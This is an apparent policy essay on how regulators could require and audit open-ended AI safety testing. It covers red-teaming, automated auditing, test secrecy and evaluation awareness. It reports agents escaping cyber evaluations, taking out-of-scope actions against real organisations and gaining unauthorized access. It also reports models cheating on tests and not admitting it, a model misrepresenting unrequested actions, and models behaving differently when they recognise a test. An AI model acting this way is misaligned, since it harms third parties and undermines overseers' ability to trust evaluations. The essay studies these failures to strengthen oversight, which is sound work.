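**Expert red-teaming** suits problems where a skilled person can follow a hunch. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, reports how long AISI's red team took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The team still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

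Hours of expert effort are a useful measure because a regulator can compare them across models without prescribing the method. But the measure depends on the team, which may have learned tricks from the first model that helped with the second. A team told to look for jailbreaks would also have had no reason to notice how Heron dealt with help desks.

**Exploratory agent runs** give an agent a goal without telling it how to reach it. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company network with realistic protections and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their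 own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The results also show why the budget matters. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so a team that stopped every run after a day would have missed at least half of the model's successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and its software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. That makes the result a weaker measure of the agents' skill, but finding mistakes nobody knew about is one purpose of an exploratory run. In another run, described on AISI's blog in April 2026, researchers put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings.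 Despite their precautions, it worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator.

Irregular makes exploration more realistic by giving agents real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software. However, it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level.

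**Automated auditing** replaces the human questioner with a model. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 to let researchers try out an idea about a model's behavior in minutes. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviors such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

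Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed on each model and three judges scored every transcript, giving 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the auditor asked. A person testing by hand could have found this behavior, but would have struggled to compare it across so many models.

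The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a library with more seeds about deception would produce more deception. To make the seeds more realistic, Anthropic moved the opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary business, but some models unexpectedly missed them. A low score could then mean either that a model had declined an opportunity to misbehave or that it had missed it.

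Petri covers a wide range, but people still choose the seeds, and the auditor is unlikely to stage a help desk scenario unless someone writes a seed for it. Anthropic advises users to brainstorm broadly, including situations that seem implausible today, then try rough drafts on a few models, discard the uninformative drafts and revise the rest after reading the transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines a chosen behavior in more depth, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see Petri's results as neutral.

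A regulator can test evaluators by planting a danger for them to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The researchers also didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that this method would catch a model that does.

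### How much is still out there?

The testers will never know that they have found every danger, but they can estimate how likely their next finding is to be new. They can do this with a method that Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose the log contains 200 findings, sorted into kinds. "Heron persuades someone to give up a password" has turned up 30 times and "Heron hides a failed step from the user" 11 times, but 24 kinds have turned up only once. If $N$ is the number of findings and $n_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once, the **Good–Turing estimate** is

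$$P(\text{next finding is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{24}{200} = 12\%$$

This works because a finding picked at random from the log can be treated as if it had just arrived. It would be new only if the other 199 included nothing of its kind, which is true of 24 of the 200. So about 12% of further findings would be of new kinds, or about three of the next 25. The share falls as the search goes on, because a kind is no longer new once it has been found. The estimate is also rough. If ten other kinds had each turned up exactly twice, the 95% range would be about 6% to 18%.

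The 12% applies only to what these eight people would find if they carried on with the same version of Heron, the same tools and the same habits. If a hospital pharmacist replaced the fraud investigator, or if the agents got ten times as long for each run, the old log would no longer be a guide to what the team would find. A figure near zero may mean that Heron has little left to discover, or that the team has run out of ideas.

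The team can also distort the estimate accidentally. If it follows up the help-desk lead and logs 200 more password resets, $N$ doubles and the estimate drops to 6%, although nobody has looked anywhere new. The count should include only findings from the broad search, before any follow-up. The team also needs to decide early what counts as one kind. If it counts resets by phone and by email separately, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

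The estimate doesn't distinguish between serious and trivial findings. The next new kind of finding might be a way to poison a reservoir or a tendency to give wrong train times. The team could repeat the calculation for serious findings alone, but it would probably have too few for a useful estimate.

A sensible stopping rule uses both the estimate and the list of open leads. The team could agree beforehand to continue until the estimate is below 5% and every serious lead has been followed to a conclusion. It should then spend some of the remaining time searching in a different way. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. That saves money when testers know what they are measuring, but they can't infer from a stable result on known questions whether they should ask others.

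### What a regulator can check

Open-ended testing has no fixed content for a regulator to check, so the regulator has to rely on what goes into the testing and the record it leaves. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets standards for most of these inputs and records. The standards apply to all the evaluations in a full risk assessment, including the open-ended testing that Measure 3.2 requires.

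| | What the code demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers** | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk; qualified independent evaluators as well as the developer's own team | How many, and who pays them |
| **Access** | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | What counts as adequate |
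| **Information** | As appropriate, the model's specification, relevant training data and past test results | What the developer may withhold |
| **Time** | Enough to design, debug, run and analyze the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods | How much of that goes to open searching |
| **Budget** | Enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, plus adequate staff and engineering support | Any figures |

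A PhD is one indication of a tester's expertise, and three years' work in a directly relevant field is another, so the former help-desk manager could qualify. Twenty business days is only four weeks, however, and has to cover everything from designing the tests to analyzing the results. If setup takes a week and analysis another, two weeks remain for the search. By comparison, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate four incidents it had already found, and promised as much more time as METR thought necessary. METR can also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

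The code lets a developer go without independent evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offered little money and awkward dates could easily fail to find evaluators, so the AI Office should ask what terms it offered.

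Evaluators' independence also depends on the terms they work under. Under Appendix 3, developers may not store or analyze what outside evaluators type into the model, or what it returns, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise Heron's developer could quietly train Heron to pass the help-desk test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Within those limits, auditors would be free to choose their methods and to widen an audit in response to what they find.

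The developer's report to the AI Office must include all results relevant to understanding the risks, how the evaluators got them, and the evaluators' access and resources. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents left the task in 10 of 122 runs, and five transcripts drawn at random would have included at least one of those runs only 35% of the time. A reader would need 31 transcripts for a 95% chance. Developers must also submit any transcript that materially adds to the understanding of a risk, but they can only submit the ones they notice. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should do so routinely for tests with agents.

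The code doesn't explicitly call for a log of what the testers tried. Without one, a reader can't tell whether "we found no danger in chemistry" is based on sixty careful attempts or one afternoon of casual testing. A regulator could require a dated log of every line of inquiry, including those that led nowhere, with the effort spent on each and the reason for dropping it. The next team could use the null results to decide where not to start and what to retest, since next year's model might be able to carry out an attack that this year's model couldn't after forty hours.

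When testers find no danger, their report is useful only if it is specific enough for someone else to check. For example, they could report that two biologists spent nine days testing for help with toxins, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and that in 60 attempts they got no more help than a textbook offers. The log of these attempts should stay confidential where it would help an attacker, with a summary for the public.

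### The agents that left the task

In 2026, several AI agents acted outside the cyber tests they were taking. These cases are the best available evidence on whether a list of threats or an open-ended search is more likely to catch a danger nobody expected.

| Case | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face, July** | OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and breached a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed the source |
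| **AISI's test, July** | Agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them against real people and organizations | Security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system |
| **Anthropic's tests, from January** | Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic searched its old transcripts |
| **AISI's Astra simulations, September** | GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none | AISI designed the test to look for it |

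The simulation figures and the account of the Hugging Face breach come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026). A senior Anthropic researcher, quoted in *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026), told his team to remember the breach as "the first true AI safety incident".

In AISI's July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, partly because a human reviewer had refused to approve malicious code. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the systems the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. This omission may have contributed to the incident, and it makes "out of scope" harder to define in a rule.

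A scenario score would probably have missed AISI's incident. The evaluation measured whether agents could solve a simulated network, and the most serious outside actions failed, so they could not have raised the agent's score. Heron's third scenario, in which it tries to copy itself to an outside server, would also have missed the incident, because AISI's agents used internet access that AISI had given them and never tried to break out of the sandbox. That scenario is closer to what happened at OpenAI, where the agents did break out, but a scorer looking only for copies of the model might still have recorded nothing.

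A score can even count misbehavior as success, as one of METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The simplest fix is to report out-of-scope actions separately from the score in every prescribed test. Evaluators can do this without predicting what the agent might do, because they only need to know what it was allowed to do.

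It is less clear that an open-ended requirement would have found the problem earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already subject to one under the European code. Anthropic had also used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Yet Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Although the auditing was open-ended, it had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the underlying duties, so this case doesn't fully test a legal requirement, but it is a reason not to expect too much from one.

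A requirement to read transcripts would probably have done better. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. Someone who checked each cyber run for contact with outside systems could have found it before Anthropic trained or tested several later models.

A duty to follow up on leads might also have helped. AISI published its findings on cheating on July 21. GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted it in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios. The out-of-scope actions in AISI's own runs began on July 25. A team that had just learned that every model cheats might have asked what such a model would do with an internet connection. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted this risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. Four days is a short time to change a testing program, but the cheating must have been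 in the transcripts before July 21.

Once the danger was known, researchers could measure it. AISI built simulations from the July incident, and Anthropic built a replica. In Anthropic's replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Both organizations warn that models may behave differently when they suspect a simulation. AISI also says that past incidents are valuable for assessing new models, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

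### Objections to an open-ended rule

An open search depends on the testers' imagination, and Anthropic's missing exercise shows that a capable team can overlook something that seems obvious afterwards. But a list of scenarios also depends on imagination, and it can't change once a test is under way. Heron tried the help-desk trick while pursuing another goal, so nobody on its team had to invent it. Giving agents broad goals and reading what they do can therefore reveal dangers that testers would not have thought of. This works better for a model's own misbehavior than for misuse, because Heron won't describe an unusual poison to people who never ask about poisons. The choice of testers therefore still matters when testing for misuse.

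Another complaint is that results from open searches can't be compared. If Heron's testers report eleven serious findings and a rival's report four, the rival may have a safer model or a less thorough team. Fixed tests don't necessarily solve this problem. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations. Both organizations measured whether the models left their assigned task, but they used different tasks.

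A regulator can compare models by running the same test on all of them, and an open search can supply that test. If Heron's testers discover the help-desk problem in March, the regulator can send their ninety scenarios to every developer in April. It can compare the searches themselves only by effort, access, and how well each team finds planted problems. It should not publish a ranking of developers by their testers' findings, because that would reward developers for hiring testers who find little.

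The last difficulty is enforcement. A developer can provide the time, access and experts, and the testers may still not try very hard. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and they propose a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The regulator can treat a false or missing log as a breach without proving that the model is dangerous. It could also pick a few models each year and send in a second team that hasn't seen the first team's log. If the second team finds the help-desk problem within two days after the first team missed it in six weeks, the regulator has good reason to ask how the first team conducted its search.

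## Publishing, protecting and revising the required tests

If the regulator sends the ninety help-desk scenarios to every developer in advance, a developer could train its model to fail only those ninety. Keeping them secret would leave developers unable to prepare and outsiders unable to check whether the test is any good. A full description of the water-company scenario would also help someone who wants to stop the pumps, because it would explain how an office computer can reach them.

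A leaked test for danger can mislead the regulator in either direction. Developers want low scores on such a test, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they want high scores, and training on the test makes a model look more capable than it is. Heron could look safer than it is if it learned to refuse any request that mentions pumps but would still help someone attack a gas pipeline. It could also look more dangerous than it is if its training data included the test's solutions by accident.

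### What to publish and what to keep back

A requirement has several parts, and the regulator can decide about each one separately.

| Part | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk category** | Cyberattacks | Everyone |
| **Scenario outline** | A programmer without security training attacks his water company's pumps from his own desk | Everyone |
| **Test items** | The simulated network, its flaws and its passwords | Only the evaluators, while the items are in use |
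| **Scoring rule** | 100 attempts of 100 million tokens each, at most 5 successes, and a definition of cheating | Everyone, apart from any steps that reveal the attack route |
| **Result** | 2 successes in 100 | Everyone, with full records only for the regulator, the developer and people who can fix the flaws |

The most important distinction is between a test's outline and its items. If Heron's developer reads the outline and trains Heron until it can't help anyone attack water pumps, the rule has worked. But a developer that has the items can train Heron to fail on one simulated network without making real pumps any safer. American nuclear regulators similarly describe in public the attackers a plant must defend against, but withhold the precise details.

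Export controls are another precedent. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments have for decades published the thresholds at which export controls apply to a product, such as the key length of encryption software, while classifying their methods of assessment. A company could work out its obligations without seeing the tests.

### Executive Order 14409

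The US federal government has been much more secretive. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

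The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The access period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe. The section of the order that requires this framework states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing.

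The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered model. The service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The order's text already leaves one gap, because the benchmarking concerns only cyber capabilities. Heron could be excellent at explaining toxins and still not be covered.

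On August 3 the White House said the framework was finished. It didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She objects that, without published criteria, the review depends on officials' discretion and companies' relationships with them. While the agencies were still working on the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Roughly 100 organizations had early access, and nobody had published the rules for choosing them.

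She wants developers, customers and members of Congress to be able to find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She also wants the developer to be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This deadline would prevent indefinite delays, but a developer could benefit from stalling. The review period should therefore start when the testers have working access to the model, not when the developer files a form.

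Secrecy can also favor large companies over small ones that can't see the rules and so can't plan for them. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

The White House argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information, and it doesn't plan to publish all the unclassified material either. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* said of the unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A Semafor columnist who defends the secrecy concedes that nobody approves medicines or cars by secret methods, but thinks the science of AI safety is too young for the government to have much worth hiding. He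 thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defense, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

This is a good argument for keeping the test results secret, but a weaker one for keeping the procedure secret, because a developer can know the deadline for a decision without learning how the NSA tests its model.

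### What has happened since August

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In a proposed court order, it asked for all non-exempt records by September 30, with a list justifying anything the agencies withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

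In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". This doesn't show which tests were run or how the model performed.

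The government answered Protect Democracy on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

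The list of withheld records shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, mostly emails, identified for AI companies the trusted partners that could have early access to a model. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. It cites national security, a cybersecurity law and the confidentiality of internal deliberations as grounds for withholding the framework, and says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

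The seven-page document probably doesn't contain many test items. The order also treats the classified benchmarking and the voluntary framework as separate tasks, so the government could probably publish much of the framework without exposing the tests. The document may mention a sensitive threshold, but officials could black out that passage. However, they told Protect Democracy that they couldn't reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

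Other federal testing has also become less visible. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the Commerce Department's testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political influence over the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

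A voluntary accord between the White House and leading AI companies, signed in September, adds outside auditors. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could each meet both deadlines with a different test.

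### How much of a stress test banks should see

The Federal Reserve has become more open about its stress tests and has asked the banks it tests to comment. *Banks grapple with Fed's double deadline on stress-test plans* (2025) describes two overlapping consultations. Banks had until December 1, 2025 to comment on the draft scenario for the 2026 test, and until January 22, 2026 to comment on a broader proposal about scenario design and the transparency of the models that calculate their losses.

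Publishing the scenario is less risky than publishing the models. A bank that knows the test will include a deep recession can prepare for one, which is the purpose of the test. If it also knows the models, it can look for their mistakes. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% of their value in a real recession, but the supervisor's model predicts only 4% for one of them. A bank that moves $10 billion from the other kind into that one cuts its predicted losses by $200 million without becoming any safer.

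If the model is secret, however, and it overestimates a bank's losses, the bank can't point out the error. The bank has to hold extra capital, and the supervisor keeps using a bad model. Outsiders can't find the 4% mistake either.

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI test items than for bank models, because a bank has to buy and sell assets to exploit a flaw in the formula, while a developer can easily train a model on a hundred test items. But AI evaluators can write new items for the next round and open the old ones to criticism to help find errors, at least where the old items wouldn't help an attacker.

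### Tests the developer has never seen

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, illustrates hidden tests with an invented company called Unicorn AI. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, government examiners work inside the company permanently, much as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. A separate team of specialists tests the models. The story goes like this:

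1. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before it starts using a new model internally.
2. The specialists get the model without its safeguards and have 30 days to test it. They can extend this only for cause and in writing.
3. They run tests that Unicorn has never seen, with their own tools, in an isolated environment that the government controls. Unicorn supplies the computing power but stays out of the room.
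4. The specialists get much further on cyberattacks than Unicorn's own testers did, and the model crosses a threshold in Unicorn's published safety framework.
5. Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. It has to pause internal use of the model while it improves its safeguards and repeats its tests.

The isolated environment matters as much as the hidden questions, because running the test on the developer's ordinary servers would leave the questions in their logs.

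The story is fiction, so it can't show that such a team would find more than the developer did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's actual proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls for federal teams to test models but doesn't mention unseen tests. A team like the one in the story would also be hard to staff, because its specialists cover the same kind of danger at every company, which requires more experts than a center with $10 million a year can easily hire.

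Comparing a model's scores on hidden and published tasks can show whether its developer has trained it on the published ones. Suppose a model called Heron solves 10% of 100 published tasks and 40% of 100 hidden tasks, although older models found the two sets equally hard. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so Heron has probably learned to fail the published tasks. A smaller gap is weaker evidence, because even if Heron's true success rate were 35% on both sets, chance would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in seven.

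A developer also needs a way to dispute a result on a test it hasn't seen. The regulator could show the developer the records of the attempts that led to the result and then stop using the test items those records reveal. If the items are too dangerous to show, an independent expert with a security clearance could review them on the developer's behalf.

### A coding test that went bad

In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of 500 programming tasks, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

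The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI had picked because they looked suspicious. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is still enough to make a threshold unreliable. If the checks on all 82 rejected correct work, a model that solved every task would score only 83.6%. If a regulator had treated any score above 85% as a warning sign, a model that was excellent at programming might never have triggered it, while one that remembered the expected answers could have.

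Faulty checks are harder to find when a test is secret, so secret tests need their own auditors. The auditors should start with the tasks that every model fails, as OpenAI did, because such a task may be hard or may be impossible to pass with any answer.

### When the model recognizes the test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model might notice that the company in the scenario has no history, that its employees all write in the same style, or that the pump network is suspiciously easy to access. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test underestimates the danger.

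Suppose Heron never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and testers see no failures in 3,000 runs. Only the runs in which it did not recognize the test are informative.

| Share of tests Heron recognizes | Informative runs | Highest failure rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| **50%** | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| **90%** | 300 | 1% |
| **99%** | 30 | 9.5% |

If Heron recognizes every test, more runs will not help. Even if it misses some, the figures in the table may be too low, because the tests it misses might be the ones with the least tempting opportunities.

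Test awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. In the worst of the break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests, the model's reasoning treated its surroundings as simulated. That assumption may lead a model to do things it would otherwise avoid. The regulator therefore can't correct every score by adding the same safety margin.

Testers can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A better check is to run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that imitates a customer's records as closely as possible. If Heron lies to the help desk in 2% of the obvious tests and 12% of the realistic ones, its behavior depends on whether it recognizes a test. If the rates are the same, the signs may have no effect on Heron's behavior, or it may have recognized both versions as tests.

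Prescribed scenarios are especially easy for a model to recognize once they're public. News articles about the water-company test may end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then treat a real water-company programmer's question about pumps as a test. Evaluators can change the surface details without changing the difficulty, for example by moving the same attack to a dairy's refrigeration controls.

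An open-ended search is less predictable than a fixed test, but a model can still recognize it because the testers invent companies, play colleagues and ask odd questions. The testers can change their approach during the search, which a fixed test doesn't allow. Records from real use provide a check on both methods. If Heron deceives help desks in one of every thousand test jobs but one of every hundred customer jobs, the tests have missed something, whether or not Heron recognized them as tests.

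### A rule for changing the tests

The regulator should decide how to revise the tests before any revision is needed, because every revision will help some developers and hurt others. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes reviews on a fixed cycle, in which the regulator would use companies' published commitments, independent research and its own examiners' findings. The regulator could add new areas of risk but not simply drop old ones, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. In the Unicorn story, companies get 60 days to update their safety frameworks after a revision.

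A fixed cycle alone is too slow for a leaked test. The regulator could review everything twice a year and also respond to particular events:

| Event | Change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Items leak or prove faulty** | Replace the items | The evaluation team, immediately |
| **Nearly every new model succeeds, or none ever does** | Build a harder or easier version | The evaluation team, after running both versions |
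| **An incident or an open search reveals an unlisted danger** | Consider a new scenario | The regulator, after a short consultation |
| **Attackers' tools or companies' defenses change** | Update the scenario's details | The regulator, with advice from people who run the target systems |
| **A danger fits none of the risk categories** | Add a category | The legislature |

The evaluation team can't consult developers about new items without showing them the items, but it can publish how many it replaced and why. New scenarios do need consultation, because they change what developers have to prepare for. If a danger is urgent, the regulator could require a new scenario at once, with the requirement lapsing after six months unless the regulator confirmed it. Except in urgent cases, a developer that has already started testing should be able to finish under the old version. Otherwise, the regulator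 could delay a release indefinitely by revising the test.

To keep results comparable when it replaces a simulated network, the regulator should run several older models on both the old and new networks. Developers would have to keep a few old models available for this. If models that succeed in 5% of attempts on the old network succeed in about 2.5% on the new one, the old limit of 5 successes in 100 corresponds to 25 in 1,000. Using 1,000 attempts gives a more precise estimate, because 3 successes in 100 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, while 30 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 2% to 4.3%.

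The regulator should also check the new limit against the risk it has decided to accept. In the earlier calculation, the limit was 5 in 100 because experts thought that 40% of simulated successes would also work at a real company. If the new network is realistic enough to raise that figure to 80%, the same accepted risk gives a limit of 2.5 in 100, which matches the result from the older models. If the older models had given 10 in 100, the regulator would have had to find out which estimate was wrong before setting a limit.

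This is also a sensible way to apply the rule that safety margins never fall. The accepted risk stays the same, while the number of permitted successes can rise or fall as the test changes. If the number could only fall, the limit would become needlessly stricter each time the regulator built an easier network.

A regulator can replace a worn-out test and keep the threat scenario it was written for. A long run of models failing the test isn't a reason to drop the scenario either, because the next model may succeed. If every new model succeeds, the danger is no longer in doubt, and the regulator can spend less on measuring the ability and more on testing whether the safeguards stop people from using it.

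The regulator should retire a scenario when its harm is no longer plausible or when it duplicates another scenario. For example, if water companies physically separate their pumps from their office networks, the programmer can no longer reach the pumps from his desk. An inspector should confirm the separation, and the regulator should publish its reasons for removing the scenario. If a company later reconnects its pumps so that engineers can work from home, the regulator should put the scenario back on the list.
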